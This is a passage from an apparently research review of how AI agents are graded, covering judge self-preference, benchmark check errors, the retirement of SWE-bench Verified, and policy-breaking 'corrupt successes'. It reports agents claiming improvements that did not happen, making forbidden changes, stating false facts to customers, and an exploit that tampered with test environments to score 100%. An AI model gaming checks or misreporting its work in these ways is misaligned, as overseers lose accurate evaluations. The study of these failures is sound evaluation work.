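| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Support from the other three judges |
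|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The first and last columns compare different judges on the same answers, so the difference between them measures the bonus a judge gives its own family. That bonus was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, an average of 6.7. Comparing the first two columns instead makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge neutral, because the other judges also preferred Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's. Adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the answers did not reduce the estimated effect.

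These were weak judges by current standards. They changed their pick in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the panel agreed with two human annotators on only 57.1% of the pairs where the annotators agreed with each other. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size may differ in newer models.

A mixed panel dilutes family preference but does not remove it. Suppose judges from developers A, B and C each add 0.6 points to the scores of their own family's agents. Averaging the three judges' scores adds 0.2 points to every agent from A, B or C, so comparisons among those agents are fair. An agent from developer D gets no bonus, which puts it at a 0.2-point disadvantage. If the panel has two judges from A and one from B, A's agents gain 0.4 points and B's agents gain 0.2.

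In Awuni and colleagues' data, panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates reached a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these differences come from family preference, because changing a panel's size or members can also change the result in close cases.

A single judge avoids favouring its own model family only if no agent in the comparison belongs to that family. If a Claude agent is compared with a GPT agent, a GPT judge is no more neutral than a Claude judge. Even a judge from a third developer may prefer the agent that behaves more like it.

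A judge from a different model family also can't use evidence it isn't shown. On a sample of 150 conversations, Bodhwani and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rate how satisfied the customer would be, without showing them the task or the tool calls. Of the conversations each judge rated as satisfactory, 59.5% had failed, close to the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Judges from different families may also share errors, which limits how much a panel can improve on a single judge. Averaging the ratings of all four GAUGE judges still favoured the worse agent in 31% of the close pairs, as often as Opus 4.8 alone.

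### Models that judge their own actions

Very little of this evidence concerns individual steps. The studies by Chen, Spiliopoulou, Awuni, Krishna-Kumar and their colleagues used single answers, and those by Bodhwani, Ng and their colleagues used whole conversations. Preferences might be weaker for steps that consist of a short tool call, because such a call has little recognisable style. But shared errors could matter just as much, since a judge that would have made the same mistake may mark the step as correct.

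*Counsel* (2026) examines individual parts of agent runs on τ-bench retail tasks and the data-science coding tasks of DA-Code. It compares how often judges criticise agents from their own family and from other families. A lower rate of criticism for related agents would not by itself show bias, because those agents may have made fewer mistakes. Human labels could help distinguish bias from a real difference in quality. Fan and colleagues' labelled steps include work by a Qwen agent and verdicts from both Qwen and unrelated judges, so researchers could apply the methods described above to them.

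*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on actions. Models rated the same action both when it was presented neutrally and in a follow-up question after taking it themselves. They often rated it as safer and more correct in the follow-up. In one setting, a model was five times more likely in the follow-up to approve a code patch written after a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads).

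The action was identical, so its quality can't explain the difference. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action and weaker when another model or a person had produced it. Asking for the grade in a new conversation, without indicating who took the action, should avoid at least part of this bias, but it would not remove a preference that comes from familiar text or shared errors.

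In the extreme case, the agent alone decides whether its work has succeeded. Park and Choi tested this with an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. After each change, a simulator that the agent could not access calculated how many visitors would sign up. One version accepted the changes that the agent judged successful, one had a stronger model read the files and the changes, and one accepted only changes that increased sign-ups in the simulator. Each version had three runs of six rounds, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

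| Who accepted the changes | Harmful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run that relied on the agent's own reports, three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer testimonials and other plausible features, which cut sign-ups to 91, but it reported each change as an improvement.

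This small pilot shows the danger of accepting an agent's own report. It does not measure self-preference, because the system accepted any change that the agent made and explained, without asking the agent to grade the result. An agent expects its own changes to help, and this one could not see the simulator's results. Nor could the stronger model, so it had to guess which features the simulated visitors liked. One of the "helpful" changes that the stronger model rejected was the removal of email verification, which raised the sign-up count but might have let in fake accounts.

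Park and Choi also ran a task with five requirements that a judge could check in the files, such as the presence of an email field and a limit on text length. On this task, the stronger model made no errors. Half the changes that the system accepted on the agent's word still achieved nothing, because the system never checked them against the requirements.

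## Checking the outcome instead: the argument and its measured errors

In Park and Choi's test, the agent reported an improvement after every change to its website, but only the count of sign-ups reliably separated the helpful changes from the harmful ones. An outcome check applies the same idea to any task whose result a program can test. Several teams have audited such checks and found many errors in them too.

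### How the checks work

In τ²-bench, each customer-service task has an answer key that lists the actions of a correct agent. The scoring program works out what the database should look like after those actions and compares this with the database the agent left. If the key contains a refund of 90 euros and the agent refunds 100, the two databases differ and the run fails. It also fails if the agent refunds 90 euros but cancels another order by mistake. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a task can also require certain tool calls or a given piece of text in the agent's messages, such as an amount.

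Outcome checks for coding agents run tests on the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the tests in SWE-bench, whose problems come from open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. After the run, a program applies the agent's changes and runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw, and the run fails if any test fails. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set already passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches agents that break something else while fixing the issue.

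In OSWorld, agents do desktop tasks on a virtual machine, and each task comes with scripts that compare part of the machine's final state with what the task called for. If the task is to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet, the script could open the saved file and check the cells, so an agent that typed the right formulas but never saved the file would fail.

### Four premises and their objections

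The argument for outcome checks has four premises. The end state does not depend on the agent's account of it, the check gives the same result every time, it does not favour any model family, and it leaves the agent free to choose its route. Each is roughly true but has limits.

An agent's claims don't change the database, so a check of the database can catch the false successes that Advani's judges missed. That fails if the check relies on something the agent merely declares. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found this fault in one of their own checks. The task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow, and the check read one measure of the simulation's accuracy from the program's own output. A 134-line program that simulated nothing copied the known solutions from the task description and always reported zero, the perfect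 score, for that measure. It got full marks after the researchers renamed one output field.

An agent may be able to tamper with the check. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. The official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and the scoring program accepted whatever results they produced.

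A program that reads the same records twice normally returns the same verdict, but the environment around it can vary. When Zhang and colleagues ran the tests for 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times on the same solutions, the verdicts differed between runs on two tasks. Model judges can vary more. The same team gave identical input twice to the model judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, with its randomness setting at zero, and the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. A consistent check can still be inaccurate, since one with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time.

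The biases described in the previous section don't directly affect a program that compares records, because its result doesn't depend on how familiar a model's writing is. A check can still favour some models by accident. If hidden tests require a detail that the task never mentions, a model that was trained on the original solution has an advantage. Selective repairs can also bias the results. A developer who re-examines only the tasks that its own model fails will remove the errors that lowered that model's score, but may leave the errors that lowered other models' scores.

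A check on the end state gives the same credit to an agent that finds an order by phone number as to one that uses the order number. But many checks allow less freedom. For example, a test that calls a function by a particular name rejects every solution that uses another name. Conversely, a check that accepts any route to the right result also passes an agent that got there by breaking a required procedure.

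### One set of runs, several graders

The most direct comparison of checks and judges is *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), which graded the same 2,160 τ²-bench runs in several ways. The agents were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, working on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. The main judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read each conversation with its tool calls and graded it twice. It gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's outcome check on only 56.2%.

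Nearly all the disagreement came from the judge passing runs that the check failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the check passed. These counts imply that it passed about 96% of all runs. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the check on 53.4% of runs, and Cohen's kappa between this judge and the check is only about 0.07. The judge's consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because two graders that each passed 95% of runs at random would agree about 90% of the time.

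Im also tested a one-line rule that makes no model call:

pass if (the task calls for a change to the database) = (the agent changed the database)

A run passes if the agent made a change when one was needed and made none otherwise. The rule doesn't check what the agent changed, so a refund of the wrong amount passes.

To find out which graders were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. The table shows how well each grader matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, with the results weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The two error rates are calculated from the published figures, with wrong passes as a share of faulty runs and wrong fails as a share of sound runs.

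| Grader | Agreement with people | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 81.8% | 16% | 20% |
| One-line rule | 76.6% | 50% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 73.7% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 58.4% | 92% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0% | 74% |

The outcome check did best, but it disagreed with the annotators on almost one run in five. Its 8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge than GPT-4.1 mini, is only slightly larger than chance could explain. The difference between Sol and the one-line rule could easily be due to chance.

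In 11 runs, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. In one, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 runs when it read shortened conversations and 10 when it read the full ones. Adding the airline's or shop's policy to its prompt did not help. Sol passed six of the 11 without the policy, and the one-line rule caught all 11.

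With only 11 cases, Sol's six out of 11 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 79%. The rule also used information that the judges lacked, because it took from the answer key whether the task called for a change. Im counted a run as a forbidden change only if the agent had changed the database on a task whose key called for no change. The rule tests for exactly this, so it could not have missed any of the 11.

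A fairer test covers all 53 runs in which the annotators found something wrong with how the agent decided to change the data or leave it alone. The outcome check marked 40 of them as failures, Sol 34, the rule 24 and GPT-4.1 mini 8. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent was right to change something but got the content or timing of the change wrong.

With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed 51 of the 53 runs. It also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect, compared with 11 without the policy. Some of those 40 verdicts may be defensible, because the annotators had agreed to judge policy compliance by the final state and ignore missteps that the agent later corrected, while Sol may have applied the policy to every step. But a judge that rejects about three quarters of the correct runs is of little use to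 a team that wants to know whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly.

### Sound work that checks reject

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the check rejected its work. In the other seven the task was broken, so no agent could have completed it.

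| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Sound work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The benchmarks go wrong in different ways. WebArena often compares the text of an answer, and it rejected an agent's correct list of the five single-book recommendations in a set of forum posts. AssistantBench uses the live web, where search engines stopped working or required proof that the agent was human. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena, which reads specific records and fields in business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but with so few runs its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. WebArena's could be anywhere from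 10% to 42%.

People reviewed the labels for only 104 of the 150 runs. Two models first labelled every run, and people then reviewed the 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, plus another 30. The remaining 46 labels rest on agreement between the two models.

The 15.3% is also a share of recorded failures, and the share of sound work that a check rejects can be very different. Suppose every pass is correct and, as in this audit, 10.7% of fails are sound runs. If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, about five of its 50 fails are sound, so the check has rejected about a tenth of its sound runs. If the agent passes only ten, nearly ten of its 90 fails are sound, so the check has rejected about half. Lù and colleagues also found that rule-based checks under-report success on web tasks.

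*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct run that fails because of one wrong number in the answer key. A customer asks an airline agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly replies that the total is $708. The final database and all five expected tool calls match the key. But the key also requires the reply to contain "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer wanted to cancel, so the run fails.

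The database check worked here, and the error was in the text check. Replacing 1628 with 708 would be enough to fix the task. Until then, an agent can pass only by giving the customer the wrong total or by happening to mention 1628 elsewhere.

Three experts reviewed 496 runs for this audit. They disagreed with 51 of 312 verdicts (16%) on the two benchmarks that grade with programs, and with 41 of 184 (22%) on the two that use model judges. The tasks and agents differed, so this is only a rough comparison. Vaghasiya and colleagues list the airline example under retail tasks, which makes their breakdown by benchmark a little less certain.

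### Faulty work that checks accept

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Establishing best practices in building rigorous agentic benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. It passed because many of these tasks test whether the agent refuses a request that the policy forbids, and a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does.

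Zhang and colleagues found that doing nothing still earns full marks on 23 of the roughly 50 τ²-bench airline tasks. These tasks can detect a forbidden change, but an agent that gives up also passes them. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a run in which a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything, and the run passed.

The do-nothing agent is a simple example of testing a check by giving it solutions already known to be right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues built several runs from each τ²-bench answer key. Runs that followed the key exactly or added a harmless extra lookup should pass. An empty run should fail, and so should near-misses that left out one required step or slightly changed one value, such as an amount.

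The outcome check judged every test run correctly on 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, catching an average of only 53% of the near-misses per task. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the database comparison could not distinguish a correct run from an empty one. The check never rejected a run because of a harmless extra lookup.

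Zhang and colleagues tested other benchmarks in similar ways. DeepSWE has hand-written tests that should accept any working implementation, and they consider these the strongest official checks they examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, the reference solution still got full marks after they removed one block of its changes. For Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, they confirmed faults in the checks for 27 of 82 tasks, counting both checks that accept wrong work and checks that reject correct work. One check was meant to test whether an agent had assigned transactions to the right customers, but it compared only five totals and gave full marks when every transaction went to "unknown customer". Another accepted a medical survival analysis with random numbers in place of the survival times.

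These counts measure how many tasks have a gap, not how often real agents benefit from one, since few agents submit a perfect solution with one block missing. Im's labels are a better guide for real runs on τ²-bench, and they suggest that the check passes about 16% of faulty runs.

The audits also differ on which kind of error is more common. Zhang and colleagues found mostly checks that were too lenient, while Liu and colleagues recorded 28 faults in their own checks, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused wrong work to be accepted. The difference probably comes from how they looked for errors. Zhang and colleagues mostly ran the checks on deliberately damaged solutions, which can only reveal wrong passes, while Liu and colleagues often investigated runs that had failed unexpectedly, which mostly reveals wrong fails.

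### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how much careful review can miss. Some tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, rejected correct fixes or depended on how the computer was set up. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three people checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard measure of coding ability, and developers quoted it when they released new models.

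According to Zhang and colleagues, a study a year after the review found that 26 of the 500 problems still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. By early 2026 the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. In one case, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working fix without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask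 for. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of all 500, although the other 362 may contain faults too. If no agent could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

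The problems and their solutions are public, and some models had memorized parts of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions almost word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Unfair tests therefore gave an advantage to models that remembered the answer.

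In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected real improvements in software development, and it stopped reporting scores. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only 484 of the 500 problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

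The best model's score of 80.3% is higher than the share of tasks that work properly, so it must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests can pass an incomplete fix, and the engineers found that they were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. On other broken tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement.

No benchmark has clearly become the new standard. Zhang and colleagues list a second version of SWE-bench Pro from September 2026. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks for testing models, instead of taking tasks from the history of public projects. DeepSWE was written this way, which avoids mismatches between issues and tests, but a third of its tasks still accept an incomplete solution.

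### Finding and fixing errors, in checks and in judges

The best argument for outcome checks may be that people can find errors in them and fix them for everyone. Once someone has corrected 1628 to 708, every team that downloads the new version gets the right verdict. A team that has saved its agents' conversations and final databases can also regrade its old runs. People can fix the software that runs the checks in the same way. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that CAIS's first large runs exposed faults in the shared evaluation framework and that CAIS contributed the fixes.

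Errors in a check are hard to find because the known good solution used to test it is usually the reference solution. That solution will always pass, even if the check requires a function name that the task never states. Zhang and colleagues tested 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the reference solution, an empty one and, where possible, one with a line missing. On 138 of these tasks, the tests correctly accepted or rejected every solution. OpenAI's engineers found unfair tests in the same benchmark because they looked for correct solutions that differ from the reference. This takes time, and even the less thorough review by Vaghasiya and colleagues took about 11 minutes of expert work per task.

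Liu and colleagues suggest two ways to find faults that the reference solution can't reveal. One is to solve each task by the method its description prescribes and see whether the result is accurate enough to pass. When they tried this, they found that four of their accuracy limits were too strict for the prescribed method to meet. The other is to look for agents that independently give the same "wrong" answer. Three models produced identical currency amounts that contradicted the reference, which turned out to contain a conversion factor that the description had never defined. Agreement among models is only a hint, since they can share a mistake. It is still worth checking for, because doing so takes almost no effort and the researchers had initially blamed the model for all but one of their 28 faults.

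Another way to test a judge is with known answers, as Zhang and colleagues did for the MCP-Atlas judge. This judge grades each answer against a list of facts, with instructions to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value.

| Input | Correct verdict | Tasks with the wrong verdict, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference facts, word for word | Pass | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase | Pass | 47 |
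| Numbers 4% off | Pass | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Fail | 40 |

A judge's errors are just as easy to find with this method, and one judge for 500 tasks is in some ways easier to maintain than hundreds of separate programs. The checks for the 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam alone run to about 43,000 lines of code. Some errors come from ordinary faults in the software around the judge. In Im's study, a model had to approve each change before the agent could make it. The model rejected a legitimate order five times because the software passed it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came at character 950. An engineer can fix this fault as easily as a wrong total.

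Errors that come from the judge's own reading are harder to fix than errors in code. A programmer can correct the 5% rule with one line of code and know that the comparison will be right for every number. With a judge, the team can only reword the prompt and test again, and the new wording may change verdicts that were right. Adding the policy to Sol's prompt fixed all six of its missed forbidden changes but caused 29 new wrong fails among the 55 fully correct runs. A fix may also not last. When Mohammadi repeated the refund test with the same model but newer software, the reply-only judge's verdicts changed.

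A team can also have a model write a program that checks the outcome, instead of having it grade the runs. People can read, test and correct that program. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes such checks from the task description and the starting environment, without seeing the answer key. On 58 τ²-bench tasks, its checks agreed with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.79. On Terminal-Bench, only 45% of the reference solutions passed, so the checks were far too strict. A team can catch this problem by testing a reference solution before relying on the check, but many tasks outside benchmarks don't come with a reference solution.

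## Right results reached the wrong way, and tasks with no checkable result

As the refund example showed, an agent can skip the eligibility check and still pass the outcome check. The same agent might also have refunded an ineligible order, and its tools might not have stopped it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in τ-bench and τ²-bench carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids.

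Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run like this a corrupt success: it passes the outcome check although the agent broke a required procedure. This study is separate from the one on ambiguous airline policies. Advani studied the reverse case, false success, where the agent fails but claims to have succeeded.

An agent can also break procedure by making a false statement. In one τ-bench run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The run got full marks because the task required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged, but the colleague might have paid her compensation she was not owed. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told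 the customer that it left at 5 pm, when it actually left at 11 pm.

Unwanted side effects are easier to detect, because comparing the whole database, as τ²-bench does, will catch them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks whose checks reject extra changes as well as wrong or missing ones. Skipped safeguards and false statements are harder to catch this way because they may leave no trace in the database.

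### How common corrupt successes are

Besides Cao and colleagues, three teams have looked for such faults in runs on τ²-bench: Sharma, Barke and Zorn (*Willful Disobedience*, 2026); Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (*Near-Miss*, 2026); and Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). Their estimates of the share of successful runs with such faults range from under 2% to 83%, largely because the teams counted different things.

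| Study | What counted as a violation | What decided | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Any breach of the agent's instructions, including message format | GPT-5 mini | 83% |
| Cao and colleagues | Forbidden actions, false statements, ignored wishes or questions | GPT-5 | 27–78% |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | A change made without a required lookup | A program written by a model | 7–16% |
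| Palumbo and colleagues | Breaches of two rules about the order of calls | A rule-based audit | Under 2% |

The last two percentages are calculated from the published figures.

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on every airline and retail task in τ-bench. GPT-5 also judged every run, given the policy, the answer key and the full record. A success counted as corrupt if it failed any of six conditions, which covered the agent's actions, its statements about the policy, its claims about what it had done, the data it reported, and its respect for the customer's wishes and questions. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt in each domain, compared with 56% in retail and 38% in airline for Kimi, and 76% and 78% for Mistral. Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi (68% against 61%), but fewer of its retail runs both succeeded and met all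 six conditions (16% against 27%).

Because these figures come from a model judge, they could contain the errors this report describes. The researchers checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments and confirmed 89.3%. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and agreed with 94% to 95% of the flags, depending on the agent. False alarms therefore explain little of the result. But reading the flagged runs can't reveal corrupt successes that the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5 was both judge and agent, so its low rate may partly reflect self-preference or blind spots it had in both roles.

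The kinds of violation matter more. The table shows how many of the 131 flagged airline runs had each kind. A run can appear in several rows.

| Violation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Misstated the policy | 58 |
| Broke the policy through an action or decision | 50 |
| Reported wrong data | 37 |
| Did something other than what it told the customer | 22 |
| Ignored a wish or a question | 11 |

If only the second row counted, the airline rates would fall to about 11% for GPT-5, 15% for Kimi and 29% for Mistral. Even that row includes minor faults, such as handing a customer to a human unnecessarily. Some mismatches between words and actions came from the test environment. In one run, the simulated customer agreed to a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking.

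Sharma and colleagues found at least one rule violation in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect τ²-bench score. Their tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from the agent's instructions and to judge whether the agent followed them. One rule forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule in 128 of all 140 runs, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect-score runs must include this violation, which usually does the customer no harm. AgentPex would therefore have found violations in almost as many perfect-score runs if it had checked only this rule.

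AgentPex also found more serious faults. The model o4-mini never broke the format rule, but it skipped a required identity check seven times. Other findings are debatable. In an airline run that Sharma and colleagues describe, AgentPex criticised the agent for not looking up two reservations again after cancelling them. That step came from a plan the judging model had predicted. The researchers checked 13 flagged violations by hand and found no false alarms, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 25%.

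Rabinovich and colleagues looked for a fault they call a near-miss. For example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but the agent cancels without checking the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is still correct.

To find such runs, the researchers used a program that a model had written from the airline's policy. For each change the agent made, this program looks up the records needed to decide whether the policy allows that change. A second program searches the run for an earlier call that gave the agent the same information, and reports a near-miss if it finds none. The agents' most common mistake was moving a customer onto a flight without first checking its status.

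Across six agents, near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database, or 4% to 8.5% of all runs. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instead counted individual changes in successful runs and found that, with a standard agent, 25.4% of airline changes and 47.6% of retail changes lacked a required lookup.

The near-miss study used a program written by a language model to search the runs, rather than having a model judge them, and the result depended heavily on which model wrote the program. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. A program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly these cases. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found them all, but well over half of the runs it flagged were false positives, and using it would have given rates of 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. The researchers discovered the problem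 through the hand labels and used Claude Sonnet 4's program for their main results.

Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 retail runs by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for violations of two rules that the benchmark does not explicitly score. In 17 runs, the agent looked up product information before the customer had logged in, and 13 of these got full marks. In 11 runs, the agent changed an order's address after changing its items, when the policy no longer allowed it, and nine of these got full marks. At most 22 of the roughly 1,180 runs with full marks broke one or both rules.

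Checking only two rules gives a minimum rate of violations. In another 1,368 retail runs, the same team enforced several dozen rules while the agents worked and blocked at least one call in 9.6% of the runs. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an LLM judge found a policy-breaking call in 9.7% of τ²-bench runs. Both figures include failed runs, and the models and rules differed. Still, for forbidden or premature tool calls on these benchmarks, about one run in ten is a more useful estimate than 83%, which mostly reflects a rule about message format.

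### From a written rule to a trace check

Programs found many of these faults, so the case against grading outcomes alone is not automatically a case for model judges. A trace check can test the steps. Suppose the shop's procedure reads: "Refund an order only if it is eligible, and refund exactly the authorised amount." A programmer can turn this into conditions on the recorded calls:

```
for every successful call refund(order, amount):
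    an earlier call check_eligibility(order) must exist
    its latest result must be "eligible"
    amount must equal the authorised amount in that result
    no earlier refund(order) may have succeeded
```

The first condition depends only on the order of the calls, while the others also depend on their content, including what the tools returned. The table compares three programs on five invented runs in which the customer is entitled to 90 euros for a kettle.

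| What the agent does | Outcome check | Order of calls only | All four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the eligibility check and pays 90 euros | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Runs the check and pays 100 euros | Fail | Pass | Pass on order, fail on amount |
| Checks the customer's toaster order, then pays 90 euros for the kettle | Pass | Pass, if it ignores order numbers | Fail |
| Looks up the kettle order twice, then does everything correctly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
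| Does everything correctly but claims to have cancelled a subscription | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Checking only that a call took place would miss a common fault. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long written procedures, found that agents often carry out a required verification and then act against its result. Their final reports still claim that they followed the handbook, often citing the sections they broke. A trace check can compare the verification result with the agent's next action, without using the report.

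Palumbo and colleagues enforced retail rules of the same form, which they wrote in Datalog, a logic language. Under these rules, an agent cannot change an order until it has read the order's details, and it can send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card in the customer's profile. A team can check such a condition after a run to grade it, or before each call to prevent a breach.

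The agents' average success rate rose when the rules could block calls, from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. If the rules had often blocked sound work, these rates would probably have fallen, although an agent can sometimes recover from a wrongly blocked call by trying again.

As with reference sequences, someone has to decide which extra calls are acceptable. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a tool for testing agents before release, leaves that decision to the owner of the workflow. In one of its cases, an agent fails for searching the catalogue before fetching a product, even if it returns the correct description.

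### What trace checks miss

The invented subscription in the last row of the table passes because the conditions don't cover what the agent writes. A program can look for a phrase such as "I have cancelled" and compare it with the agent's calls, but the agent can make the same claim in many other ways. A program also can't easily tell whether a customer has agreed. The airline rules of Palumbo and colleagues require confirmation before any change to a reservation, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a customer who agrees to change one reservation could satisfy the rule for cancelling another.

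When a rule depends on what a text means, Palumbo and colleagues include a model judge in the rule. In one of their examples, an assistant may tell a manager when somebody is free but not why they are busy. A program checks who is asking and whether they may ask, while a model checks whether the reply reveals a reason, such as a doctor's appointment. The model can miss a reason that is worded indirectly, so this part of the rule is only as reliable as the model.

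Trace checks also cover only the faults that somebody foresaw. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the policy. For example, suppose refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval, and an agent pays the same customer three refunds of 200 euros for one complaint. Each payment is within the limit, but the total is 600 euros. A rule that adds up the payments would catch this, but someone has to think of it first. A judge that reads the whole run could notice the pattern without such a rule, although the evidence in earlier sections gives little reason to rely on that.

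Writing the rules takes work, as the airline and retail policies each needed several dozen. A language model can draft them from the written policy, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may leave out a clause, add a rule that is not in the policy, or get a condition wrong. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy.

Whoever writes the rules also chooses how strict they are. *LEANGUARD* stopped 411 calls because they came at the wrong point in a run, mostly before the agent had verified the customer or read the relevant record. Two stricter rules accounted for 164 of them. Where a policy can be read two ways, as in the airline tasks with disputed answer keys, a program applies the reading its author chose.

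### When there is no single result to check

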